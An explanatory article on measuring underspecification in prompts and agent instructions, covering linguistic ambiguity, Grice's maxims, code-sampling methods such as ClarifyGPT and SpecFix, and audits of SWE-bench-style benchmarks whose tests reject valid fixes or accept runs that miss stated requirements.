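# Measuring what prompts and agent instructions leave unstated

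## What it means for an instruction to leave something out

An instruction is underspecified when it omits requirements that matter to the person giving it. People routinely underspecify the work they give to language models, writing a sentence or two and leaving the model to fill in the rest. Since about 2020, researchers have tried to measure how much users leave out, how often models fill the gaps as users would have wanted, and how serious the effects of a wrong choice are.

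A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue text, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. The text someone sends it is called a prompt. A prompt may be one line from a user or several thousand words of standing instructions that a company places before every conversation with its customers.

An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser. It reads a file, runs a command, looks at the result and picks the next step. The model only produces text, so the software around it, called the harness, carries out the commands and passes the results back. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses for programming. A harness also limits what the agent can do. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex by default keeps the agent off the network, usually confines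 it to the folder it is working in, and controls when it must stop and ask the user.

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. Researchers use a checker to decide whether the result of a run meets a requirement. The checker may be a set of tests, a script or a second language model.

### Eight gaps in a short request

Suppose a user types "write a script that deletes old backups". A requirement is a condition the result must meet for the user to accept it. This request states about one requirement, that running the script should remove old backups, and leaves at least eight other matters open.

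| What is open | Two answers that both fit the request | Where the right answer lies |
|---|---|---|
| Other files in the backup folder | Leave them alone; delete whatever is old | Any competent reader would infer it |
| The newest backup, if it is itself old | Keep it; delete it | Any competent reader would infer it |
| A file that the script fails to delete | Report it; skip it silently | Any competent reader would infer it |
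| Which folders hold the backups | One folder; several, on two disks | In the files |
| Which date gives a backup's age | The date in its name; the date of its last change | In the files |
| The language of the script | Shell; Python | In the files |
| How old is "old" | 30 days; a year | Only the user knows |
| Whether to ask before deleting | Ask each time; run unattended at night | Only the user knows |

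Anyone experienced with backup scripts knows without asking that the script must not destroy the last remaining copy of a database. They won't know which folder to use from experience, but they can find it by looking at the program that makes the backups. They can't learn from either source how long this particular user wants to keep backups, or whether the script will run at three in the morning, when nobody is awake to answer a question.

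The planning instructions in Codex make a similar distinction. *Improve plan mode prompt*, a revision of those instructions, requires the model to search the files for "discoverable facts" before it asks anything. The model must ask about preferences early, offering two to four options and a recommended default. If the user does not answer, the model uses the default and records it in the plan as an assumption.

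The sorting can change. Adding a line such as "we keep backups for 90 days" to the project's notes would record an age limit that only the user knew. OpenAI advises users to write such things down, either in the prompt or in AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions, because Codex can check its own work only if it has a description of a good result.

An unstated requirement is a requirement that the instruction does not express. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines underspecification as "the omission of essential requirements in a prompt", which leaves several behaviors possible, each valid but inconsistent with the others. Suppose a user asks for a script that deletes old records. A script that deletes them after 30 days and one that deletes them after a year both fit the request, but a user who needs last spring's records will accept only the second. A consequential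 decision is a choice like this one, which the instruction leaves open and which affects whether the user would accept the result. The request also leaves the script's variable names open, but this omits no requirement, because the user does not care what they are.

Under this definition, underspecification is a property of the instruction, regardless of who reads it. The backup request is just as underspecified for a model that guesses all eight answers correctly as for one that guesses none.

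### Missing information and double meanings

Linguists distinguish several ways a sentence can leave its speaker's meaning unclear. *Who won the last elections?* (Huang, 2025), a thesis on questions people ask language models, reviews three that bear on instructions. An ambiguous expression has several distinct meanings, as do "bank" and "I saw a man with a telescope". A vague expression has a single general meaning but no sharp boundary. Coffee beans at $1.50 a pound are not expensive and beans at $20 are, but people find it hard to say whether beans at $9.25 are. Other sentences are missing a piece, such as "Paracetamol is better", which is grammatically complete but omits what paracetamol is better than.

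The backup request has all of these. "Old" may mean made long ago or superseded, as in "my old address", and the two readings apply to different files. The first reading is also vague. The phrase "deletes old backups" also leaves out the location, much as "she's leaving" does.

But most of the table is missing information in a wider sense, which none of these descriptions covers. Even if a linguist resolved every ambiguity, fixed a boundary for "old", and filled in the folder, the request still wouldn't specify what should happen when a deletion fails. Such gaps are harder to count than double meanings. An ambiguous phrase has a fairly clear and finite set of readings, which annotators can write down, but nothing in a sentence marks where someone might have said more.

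Machine learning also has an older use of the word, from before people instructed models in prose. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, apply it to training pipelines, the procedures that turn data into a predictor such as an image classifier. A pipeline chooses a predictor $f$ from some class $\mathcal{F}$ by making the expected error on the training distribution $P$ small:

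$$\mathcal{R}_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)]$$

Here $\ell$ measures how far the prediction $f(X)$ is from the correct label $Y$. The developers then test $f$ on held-out examples from the same distribution. Let $\mathcal{F}^*$ be the set of predictors that the pipeline could return with about the same low error. If $\mathcal{F}^*$ has many members, the pipeline is underspecified, like a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. The members may behave very differently on data unlike the training data, and nothing in the pipeline selects one that behaves well. D'Amour and colleagues demonstrated this by varying choices that should not matter, such as the random seed used in training. The resulting predictors scored alike on held-out data but differed on specially designed stress tests in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from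 health records.

In both senses, a test cannot distinguish between candidates that differ in ways people care about. For example, a check that only confirms that year-old backups are gone will pass a script that also deletes the newest backup. In the older sense, the gap is in the training data and the test procedure, and training fills it before anyone uses the predictor. With a prompt, the gap is in the wording, and the model fills it anew with each request. From here on, the word has only this second meaning.

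### Why people leave things out

Carelessness explains only some of what users leave out. In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher H. P. Grice (1975) treats conversation as a cooperative activity with a shared purpose. The maxims he derives from this include two of quantity: speakers should give as much information as the current purpose requires, and no more. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six.

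Grice had doubts about the second maxim, since too much information might merely waste time. He replied that it can also confuse hearers by raising side issues, and mislead them because they will suppose that the excess has some point. If the user in the backup request had added "and do not delete the payroll database", a careful reader would wonder how the payroll database came to be in danger, and may suspect that it sits in the backup folder. A prompt that spelled out everything would be full of such false hints. Grice stated the maxims for the exchange of information, but noted that the scheme should extend to directing what others do, which is what someone writing a prompt is doing.

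How much information the purpose "requires" depends on who is listening. People can be brief with each other because they share a setting, a history and common knowledge. Huang explains that omission then saves the speaker the effort of planning and producing the words, and can also make the listener's processing more efficient. A language model has at best a small part of that background, perhaps the date, a rough location and some earlier conversations. When Huang asked Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, "When did we become a unified country?", it interpreted "we" as the United States, whereas a colleague would have known which country Huang meant. So the same seven words about backups can be enough for a colleague and too few for the model. An agent can get somewhat more of the background than a chatbot, since it can at least read the files.

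Developers also keep standing prompts short at first because they expect the model to fill gaps with common sense, as a person would. When they see behavior they dislike, they add a line against it. Yang and colleagues point out that this approach reveals only a small part of what can happen. It tends to miss requirements that apply only under certain conditions, and those that a model violates rarely but with serious results. For example, the backup script may run for months before it encounters a file it can't delete.

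A reader can also add too much to an instruction. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave, says that a model should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from. A user who asks for an essay to flow better probably does not want its content rewritten. A backup script that also compressed all the files it kept would be too liberal an interpretation, even if its author thought the compression was useful.

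### What studies measure

Studies repeatedly measure how much an instruction leaves out, how often the model fills it in correctly, how much harm a wrong guess does, and whether the model detects that something is missing.

We can measure how much an instruction leaves out by going through a list of requirements and counting those it does not express. The backup request leaves out all eight. If the user writes "delete backups older than 30 days from the archive folder", the count falls to six.

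The guess rate is how often a model meets a requirement it was not told. Suppose a model writes the script 100 times and 90 of the scripts keep the newest backup. One study might report a guess rate of 90 percent, while another might count a requirement as guessed only if nearly every output meets it, and report zero. Yang and colleagues, for example, use a threshold of 98 percent. A guess rate therefore means little without its threshold. A high rate also does not show that the model inferred what this user wanted. If half of all users want the script to ask before deleting, a model that always writes a confirmation step will be right half the time without inferring anything about the user.

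Costs vary far more than guess rates do. If requirement $i$ has guess rate $g_i$ and a wrong guess costs $c_i$, and if the costs simply add up, the expected cost of leaving everything unsaid is

$$\sum_i (1-g_i)\,c_i$$

If the model picks the wrong programming language one time in five, and the user spends five minutes getting it changed, the average loss is one minute per request. If it sets the age limit too short only one time in twenty, but the user then spends two eight-hour days reconstructing lost records, the average loss is 48 minutes. It is therefore more important to ask about the age limit, even though the model gets the language wrong four times as often. Some losses can't be measured in working time, because no amount of work will bring back the only copy of a file.

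A wrong guess can continue to harm a model's answers after the user has supplied the missing detail. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split complete instructions into pieces. One instruction asked how long a boy would need to have 60 snowballs ready if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before he is ready for the snowball fight, and the user gives the numbers one message at a time. Across six kinds of task, 15 models averaged about 90 percent when they had the whole instruction at the start and 65 percent when they received it in pieces. They tended to assume the missing details early, propose a full solution and then rely on it too heavily when the real details came. The models date from 2025 or before, with Gemini 2.5 Pro among the strongest, and another language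 model played the user, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current systems or real conversations. Laban and Hayashi think their setup understates the problem, since each simulated user eventually provided everything needed.

Noticing a gap in an instruction is separate from filling it well. A model may correctly assume that backups are kept for 30 days without showing that it regarded the number as a choice. Another may choose the wrong number but write "I assumed 30 days; change this line if you keep backups longer", so the user can correct it before it does any harm. Researchers look for stated assumptions like this one and for clarification questions. More questions are not always better, though, because an agent may ask which folder holds the backups when it could find the answer by opening a file.

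### Nobody has the complete list

All four quantities presuppose a list of requirements, and no task comes with one. A system administrator who read the table above would soon add requirements for backups that are still being written when the script starts and for shortcuts that lead to files elsewhere. A lawyer would ask whether the company must keep some records for seven years. The list also grows when one requirement is split into several, so that "report a failed deletion" becomes a log entry, an error code and an email to the person on duty. Asking the user would not complete the list, because people do not think to mention some requirements. Askell and colleagues call these "background desiderata", implicit standards that a user might leave out even when asked to spell out their goals. Their example is that the model should not switch to a different programming language.

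Yang and colleagues say that a task has no fixed set of requirements, because developers and applications have different priorities. The way they made their own lists supports this. They drew candidate requirements from existing prompts, from brainstorming by a language model and from that model's analysis of mistakes in other models' outputs. Removing near duplicates left 38 to 40 candidates for each of three tasks. They then dropped those that were too specific and had three people per task mark the ones they thought important. The three did not always agree, and Yang and colleagues kept every candidate that at least one of them chose, which gave 20 per task. Requiring all three to agree could only have made the lists shorter.

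The guess rate also depends on where the candidates come from. Those found by looking at models' mistakes lower it, because they are almost by definition items that models tend to miss. The need for a checker narrows the list further. Yang and colleagues told the model that proposed requirements to keep to objective ones that are easy to verify, and gave "the output should be interesting" as an example of a bad one. For the backup script, such a rule would probably exclude "a colleague can understand it in five minutes", though plenty of users would reject a script that didn't meet that requirement.

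The choice of which items to list can change the result even when the model and its scripts stay the same. Suppose a model always guesses correctly on the six items in the table that a competent reader could infer or find in the files, and guesses correctly half the time on each of the two that only the user knows. Its average guess rate is 7 out of 8, or 88 percent. Removing the three items that any competent reader would infer, because they seem too obvious to list, lowers the rate to 80 percent. Restoring them and adding four more items that only the user knows, also guessed correctly half the time, gives 75 percent. Comparisons that use the same list, whether between two models or between stated and unstated versions of a requirement, are therefore more reliable than any single figure for how much prompts leave out.

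## Counting the readings of questions and programming problems (from 2020)

In *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) counted the answers to 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. Researchers were already using these questions to test question-answering programs, assuming that each had a single answer. One question, about when the film *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* came out, has two answers because the film premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November.

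Min and colleagues gave paid workers a question and a search box for English Wikipedia and asked them to find every plausible answer. For each answer, the worker also made the smallest edit to the question that would leave only that answer correct, such as adding "in cinemas". Two workers searched separately for each development and test question and a third reviewed their answers, while each training question had only one worker.

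| Set of questions | One answer | Two | Three | Four or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training (10,036) | 53% | 24% | 14% | 10% |
| Development (2,002) | 49% | 23% | 14% | 13% |
| Test (2,004) | 44% | 24% | 16% | 16% |

About half of the questions had several answers. Min and colleagues think the training share is lower because a single worker misses some answers, and the test share is higher because that set contains more difficult questions. Two workers often found different answers, and their lists had an overlap score of 60.8, where 100 would mean identical lists.

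A question's wording often gives no hint of a second reading. "How many sacks does Clay Matthews have in his career?" has two answers, 69.5 and 91.5, because two football players share that name. A classifier that saw only the questions correctly judged whether they were ambiguous 67 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for always choosing the more common label.

The counts are weak evidence of whether the people asking would have minded which answer they got. Most people who ask when a film came out, for example, probably want the date it reached cinemas. The rules also let workers skip questions that seemed too ambiguous, which lowers the share, and list up to three recent seasons for a question about "the new season" of a television series, which raises it.

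Huang later used a language model to sort the questions in several large datasets and found that underspecified ones were common. Leading commercial models scored worse on these than on fully specified questions. Huang suspects the answer keys are the cause, because when a key has only one answer, a correct answer to another valid reading counts as wrong.

### Questions put to chatbots

People also ask chatbots for advice and recommendations, which usually have no list of correct answers to count. In *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, Herlihy, Neville and colleagues asked instead whether a good reply was possible without more information. They drew 600 English queries at random from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and had a language model classify them. It labeled more than 23 percent critically underspecified, meaning that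 they omit an important factor without which a good answer is difficult. One asks for places to park near 72nd Street, without naming the city.

This share is lower than the one for Google questions partly because the standard was stricter. Min and colleagues counted a question as ambiguous if it had a second plausible answer, whereas Herlihy and colleagues had a separate label for minor omissions that still allow a good reply. The 23 percent also depends on the classifier's judgment. Herlihy and colleagues checked the classifier on artificial queries from which they had removed details themselves, but the people who wrote the 600 queries never said what they had wanted. Many OpenAssistant users had experience with prompting, so Herlihy and colleagues expect a higher share among novices.

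GPT-4 usually answered directly, even when the classifier had labeled the query critically underspecified, and seldom asked a short clarification question.

### Grouping programs by what they do

Researchers can look for different readings of a programming problem without asking annotators to imagine them. They have a model write many programs from the same description, then run them all on the same inputs. If two programs give different outputs, either they implement different readings of the description or at least one has a bug.

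*ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) used this to decide when a model should ask a question. Mu, Shi and colleagues had observed that programs written from the same description usually behave alike if it is clear and differently if it is not. "Write a function to sort a list of elements", for example, does not specify ascending or descending order. In their system, a language model proposes test inputs, and many more are made from these by small changes, such as adding one to a number or repeating an item in a list. If the sampled programs produce different outputs for any input, the model compares the programs and writes a question about the difference. When ten participants answered such questions for GPT-4, the share of problems it solved on one set of short Python tasks rose from 71 to 81 percent.

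Suppose the description is "Given the ages of some backups in days, return those to delete. Backups are kept for 30 days." A model writes ten programs, and someone runs each on three lists of ages.

| Programs | Rule in the program | Ages 10, 45 | Ages 10, 30, 45 | Ages 40, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Delete anything over 30 days | 45 | 45 | 40, 50 |
| 3 | Delete anything of 30 days or more | 45 | 30, 45 | 40, 50 |
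| 1 | Delete anything over 30 days, but keep the newest backup | 45 | 45 | 50 |

The programs form three groups, of six, three and one. All ten agree on the first list, so a tester who tried only that one would conclude that the description was clear. Researchers often summarize the groups by their semantic entropy, a measure of how evenly the samples are spread. If group $i$ contains a share $p_i$ of the programs, then

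$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $H$ is $-(0.6\log_2 0.6 + 0.3\log_2 0.3 + 0.1\log_2 0.1)$, or about 1.30. $H$ is zero when all the programs fall into one group. ClarifyGPT treats any value above zero as a sign of ambiguity.

### What the 43.58 percent counts

*Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation* (Jia, Morris and colleagues, 2025) presents SpecFix, a tool that rewrites problem descriptions without asking anyone. It samples 20 programs from a model and groups them by behavior. If they all behave alike and pass the examples in the description, SpecFix leaves the description unchanged. Otherwise it picks the largest group that passes every example. If no group does, it has the model correct a program. The model then makes a small change to the description to favor the chosen or corrected program over the rejected ones.

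SpecFix modified 43.58 percent of the descriptions in three benchmarks, fixed sets of problems that researchers use to compare models. This is not the share that were ambiguous. Jia and colleagues write "modified" rather than "repaired" to avoid implying that every change resolved an ambiguity. The figure is also the plain average of twelve very different rates, one for each of four models on each benchmark:

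| Benchmark | Problems | Descriptions modified | Solved with the original description |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 164 | 20–40% | 82–88% |
| MBPP+ | 378 | 17–33% | 76–79% |
| LiveCodeBench | 175 | 66–82% | 29–38% |

Counting every problem equally would lower the average to about 39 percent. An earlier version of the study, *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (2025), used three models, left out LiveCodeBench, and reported 23.93 percent.

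Much of the disagreement on LiveCodeBench is probably due to mistakes. Its problems come from programming competitions and are much harder than HumanEval's, and a model that can't solve a problem will often fail in several different ways. The problems are also described in more detail. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026) reports that each includes a full explanation, limits on the input values, worked examples and an exact input and output format. A HumanEval problem has a short comment averaging 231 characters. If disagreement mainly reflected missing information, LiveCodeBench should therefore have the lowest rate.

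A stricter count would include only changes that helped. In the earlier version, three models each worked through 542 descriptions, for a total of 1,626 cases, and SpecFix modified 389 of them. Jia and colleagues repeated the experiment three times, and the model's success rate rose in 118 to 135 of the modified cases, fell in 38 to 44, and stayed the same in the rest. So rewriting helped in 7 or 8 percent of all cases. Some of these involved a real double meaning. For example, one description asked whether two words "have the same characters", and the new text explained that order and number of occurrences do not matter.

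Another of their examples shows how the method can miss an ambiguity. A description asked for a function that removes connections "that repeat" from a list. This could mean removing every copy of a repeated connection, or keeping the first. The example in the description required removing every copy, but all 20 programs from the model DeepSeek-V3 kept the first, so their entropy was zero. SpecFix detected the problem only because the programs failed the example.

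### When every sample makes the same guess

*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, July 2026) tested how often this happens. Richter and Papadakis gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B problem descriptions that two earlier teams, both including Papadakis, had deliberately made worse. The 378 MBPP+ problems came in ambiguous, incomplete and contradictory versions, and HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench had one underspecified version each. The original benchmark tests still defined the intended program. Each model wrote up to ten programs per description, and Richter and Papadakis compared the programs on the inputs from those tests so that poor inputs would not hide differences.

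They measured inconsistency as the chance that two of the programs give different outputs on a randomly chosen input. In the backup example, none of the 45 possible pairs differ on the first list, 21 differ on the second and 9 on the third, so the inconsistency is 30 out of 135, or 22 percent. Inconsistency rose 2.79-fold on average on the underspecified descriptions, so the assumption behind ClarifyGPT and SpecFix holds on average. However, the chart behind the 2.79 figure covers only Claude Sonnet 4.5.

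It often fails for individual tasks. All ten programs behaved identically on 50.3 to 73.0 percent of the underspecified MBPP tasks, depending on the model and the version. Even contradictory descriptions, which no program can fully satisfy, produced a single behavior in 57 to 65 percent of cases. With 25 samples per task, the share was still 24 to 62 percent across the three versions.

Programs that behave identically can all be right. GPT-4.1-mini's programs behaved identically on 50 percent of the ambiguous MBPP tasks. They were identical and wrong on 23 percent of all the tasks, a little under half of those where they were identical. On the contradictory version, they were identical on 57 percent of the tasks and identical and wrong on 50 percent. "Wrong" means failing the original tests, and a description that has lost a requirement may allow other reasonable programs, so these error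 rates partly reflect which reading the tests happen to match. The finding that the programs behave identically does not have this weakness.

The results for the other two benchmarks are harder to interpret, because removing a phrase does not always remove the information. Akli and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to make the edited versions. One version omits the instruction to insert a number "between every two consecutive elements" of a list, but keeps an example in which inserting 4 into 1, 2, 3 gives 1, 4, 2, 4, 3. A model that writes the same program ten times from this text may have inferred the instruction from the example. They found that such edits had almost no net effect on LiveCodeBench, where the text, limits and examples overlap. The MBPP figures are therefore better evidence, although they concern short Python functions, artificial gaps and models from 2025.

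Sampling shows only what the model tends to write. If a description leaves a choice open but the model always makes it the same way, the samples look exactly as they would if the description had settled the matter. Suppose a model meets some unstated requirement in a share $g$ of its programs, which is its guess rate for that requirement. The chance that two programs differ on it is

$$2g(1-g)$$

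The disagreement is 50 percent when $g$ is one half, about 4 percent when $g$ is 98 or 2 percent, and zero when $g$ is 100 percent or zero. A model that always keeps the newest backup and one that always deletes it will therefore seem equally certain, though the second may destroy a user's only copy.

Taking more samples can reveal only readings that the model sometimes adopts. If one program in ten keeps the newest backup, the probability that ten samples all miss that reading is $0.9^{10}$, or 35 percent. After ten identical results, up to 26 percent of future programs could still behave differently, at 95 percent confidence. Reducing this bound to 1 percent takes about 300 samples, which Richter and Papadakis estimate would cost over $391 for the 378 MBPP tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

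This matters most for systems that use disagreement to decide when to ask. Richter and Papadakis simulated ClarifyGPT's procedure with GPT-4.1-mini, and a second language model, which knew the intended program, played the user. Asking questions raised the share of ambiguous MBPP tasks solved from 36 to 51 percent, compared with 76 percent for the original descriptions. In 23 percent of tasks, the system returned a wrong program without asking anything. The questions concerned only differences between the sampled programs, so they could also miss what the description left out. For the backup function, the system might ask about files exactly 30 days old while every program measured age from the wrong date.

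Other uses of disagreement have the same weakness. Some researchers take agreement as evidence that a program is correct, and others choose the most common answer. Both methods can fail when all the samples share a mistake. Comparing agents that analyze the same data can likewise miss a choice that they all make. The share of descriptions that produce disagreement is also not a safe minimum for the share that are underspecified, because it includes problems that are merely hard.

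The share also changes with the model's temperature, the setting that controls how much its outputs vary, even when the descriptions stay the same. On the original MBPP problems, raising GPT-4.1-mini's temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 cut the share of tasks with ten identical wrong programs from 15.1 to 10.3 percent.

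## Comparing what benchmark tasks say with what their tests demand (from 2024)

Comparing an instruction with tests written independently of the model can reveal a gap in the instruction even when the model always fills it in the same way. Sampling programs from the model cannot reveal such a gap. Benchmarks for programming agents come with independently written tests, and since 2024 several teams have checked those tests against the instructions.

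### How an issue becomes a task

Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues released SWE-bench, the best known of these benchmarks, in 2023. They took its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Users report bugs and request features there in posts called issues. A contributor may answer an issue with a pull request, a proposed code change that usually includes tests showing that it works.

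SWE-bench gives an agent the text of an issue and the project's files as they were before a contributor's change resolved it. After the agent finishes editing, the benchmark runs two sets of tests that the agent has not seen. The first set fails on the old code and passes with the contributor's change, which serves as the reference solution. The second set passes before and after that change, and is used to check whether the agent has broken anything else. The agent solves the task only if its code passes both sets.

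The contributor wrote the first set of tests to confirm one particular fix, often after a discussion with the project's maintainers. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that a function ignored its `copy` setting and asked, "Is there anything I am missing?" The project retired the setting instead of making it work. The hidden test therefore requires a warning that support for the setting will end in version 0.24, in the exact words from the discussion. An agent would fail if it made the setting work or worded the warning differently.

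### The screening of 2024

OpenAI had 93 Python developers check 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks, with three developers rating each one. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* told them to imagine an experienced engineer who can read all the code but cannot ask for clarification, and to ignore the discussion below the issue. They gave the issue and the first set of tests a rating from 0 to 3:

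| Rating | Issue | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It is clear what a solution must do | Accept every correct solution |
| 1 | Some blanks, but one sensible interpretation | Accept most correct solutions, but may miss unusual ones |
| 2 | Vague, so that success could mean several things | Reject some perfectly reasonable solutions |
| 3 | Almost impossible to understand without more information | Too narrow or too broad, or about something else |

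OpenAI treated ratings of 2 and 3 as severe. By that standard, 38.3 percent of the issues were underspecified, and 61.1 percent of the tasks had tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded 68.3 percent of the tasks for these or other faults and chose the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified from the rest. With the best open-source harness, GPT-4o solved 33.2 percent of the new set, compared with 16 percent of the original.

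A single severe rating was enough to discard a task, and OpenAI acknowledges that this probably removed too many. The share of issues that the average developer called underspecified could be anywhere from 13 percent, if only one of the three developers objected each time, to 38 percent, if all three always agreed. Neither figure includes gaps with only one sensible way to fill them, because developers rated those 1, which did not count as severe.

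The gap between the two percentages means that in at least 23 percent of the tasks, all three developers found the issue clear enough, but at least one thought the tests would reject good solutions.

### What the screening missed

By early 2026 the best agents solved about 80 percent of SWE-bench Verified. To find out why they failed the rest, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the tasks.

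In 35.5 percent of the 138 tasks, the tests enforced a detail of the implementation. In one, a user asked that a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the contributor made up and that doesn't appear in the issue. In another 18.8 percent, the tests covered functionality that the task description left out. For example, one pull request to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues, but the benchmark gave the agent only one of them.

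OpenAI audited only these tasks, which were the hardest, so 59.4 percent is not an estimate for the whole set. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the 500.

Some models met the unstated requirements anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one task, the tests required a new parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that Django, a web framework, had added it around version 4.1. A high guess rate on a public benchmark may therefore come from memory.

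OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a Scale AI benchmark with longer tasks and more detailed instructions. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that agents and researchers judged 27.4 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks broken, while a separate group of engineers judged 34.1 percent broken. SWE-bench Verified is still used for smaller models. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (October 2026) used it to score a fine-tuned nine-billion-parameter model, which solved 66.2 percent of the tasks.

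Hiring engineers to find such faults is expensive. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, November 2026) used two language models instead, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each model read a task's instruction and tests and judged whether the tests would pass every correct fix a competent developer might write. A task counted as too strict only if both models judged that some such fix would fail. On tasks that earlier evidence had already shown to be too strict or fair, the pair flagged 89 percent of the strict ones and 4 percent of the fair ones. They flagged 23 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35 percent of those in SWE-Bench Pro.

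The 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved an average of 31 percent of the flagged tasks and 88 percent of the others. To find out whether the failed solutions were any good, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen any test requirements that went beyond the issue. They then regraded 2,186 solutions that had failed only the first set of tests, and 61 percent passed.

But loosening any test lets more solutions pass. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29 percent of the solutions that had failed now passed, and most of those they inspected were wrong. The 61 percent is therefore an upper limit on how many good solutions the strict tests rejected. The 31 percent is also a poor estimate of how often agents guessed, since an agent that passed may instead have found the detail in the project's files or remembered it.

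### Runs that pass without meeting the requirements

Tests can also check too little. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, looked for this in 4,487 runs that had passed the tests of five benchmarks. Their method, published in October, compares three collections of behavior:

$$\mathcal{B}(T_0) \subseteq \mathcal{B}(P) \subseteq \mathcal{B}(G)$$

$\mathcal{B}(T_0)$ is the behavior that the benchmark's tests check, $\mathcal{B}(P)$ is the behavior that the prompt requires, and $\mathcal{B}(G)$ is everything that the reference solution does. Each is a subset of the next. Suppose a prompt requires a script that deletes old backups and logs each deletion, but the test checks only that the files are gone. Logging is then in $\mathcal{B}(P)$ but not in $\mathcal{B}(T_0)$. If the reference script also sorts its log by file size, which the prompt doesn't require, the sorting is in $\mathcal{B}(G)$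 but not in $\mathcal{B}(P)$.

The scikit-learn task breaks this nesting because its test checks a warning that the prompt does not require. Yao and colleagues assume that such tasks do not occur, which is false for a good share of SWE-bench. The error has little effect here, because unfair tests make runs fail and the team audited only runs that had passed.

For each run, an agent using GPT-5.5 split the prompt into separate requirements, looked for any that the run might violate, and wrote a test for each suspected violation. The test had to fail on the run and pass on the reference solution, which guards against tests that no program could pass. To guard against tests that only the reference could pass, a second agent then decided whether the prompt required the behavior, without treating the reference solution as evidence.

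Of the 4,487 runs, 1,545 violated at least one requirement, or 34.4 percent.

| Benchmark | Passing runs | Violated a requirement | Success rate before and after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% → 25.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% → 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% → 36.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% → 52.9% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% → 16.5% |
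| All | 4,487 | 34.4% | 50.6% → 33.2% |

One of the clearest violations involved Navidrome, a music server. The prompt explicitly required a new database column to store the paths of album images. The run added the matching field to the program but never created the column, so the program could not save the paths. The run still passed because the only changed check in the tests was whether `cover.jpg` appeared in the list of files the program had found.

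Four fifths of the violations came from DeepSWE, so the overall figure mostly reflects that benchmark's 113 tasks. The models were Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8, GPT-5.5 and 5.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all behind the best current ones. A larger source of uncertainty is that language models made the final decision about what each prompt required. That decision is easy when the prompt names a database column, but much harder when it only implies a requirement.

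### Deciding whether a reader could have known

Yao and colleagues call a requirement explicit if the prompt states it, and implicit if it follows from the prompt and the project's documented behavior. Authors omit implicit requirements because they expect any reader to infer them, which is consistent with Grice's maxim of quantity. A reader who lacks the author's background knowledge cannot know that some of the behavior in the reference solution is necessary, even though its author thought it obvious.

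One DeepSWE task has a program write its output to a file whose path follows a colon, as in `csv-stream:/tmp/out.csv`. The prompt does not specify how to handle a path that contains another colon. The reference solution handles such paths, but many of the agents' programs do not, and no official test covers them. A programmer who thinks of Windows, where a full path begins with something like `C:`, would probably notice the problem, though one who works only on Linux might not.

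To settle such cases, Yao and colleagues use the other agents as a panel of readers. A model skips requirement $q$ if most of its passing runs on the task fail the test for $q$. They then calculate

$$\rho(q) = \frac{\text{number of models that skip } q}{\text{number of models with passing runs on the task}}$$

If the prompt states $q$, every run that fails the test is at fault, however many models skip $q$. If $q$ is implicit, the failing runs are at fault only when $\rho(q)$, the share of models that skip $q$, is at most one half, because at least half of the models then inferred it. Above one half, the fault is in the prompt. With six models, for example, the runs are at fault if three models skip the requirement, and the prompt is at fault if four do. Counting models instead of runs keeps a model with many runs from deciding the result.

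Yao and colleagues used this rule in a less intensive version of the audit, in which they wrote tests from each prompt and a few sampled runs, then applied them to every passing run. The rule assigned at least one requirement to the prompt in 29 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks, 3 of the 13 SkillsBench tasks, and both SWE-Marathon tasks.

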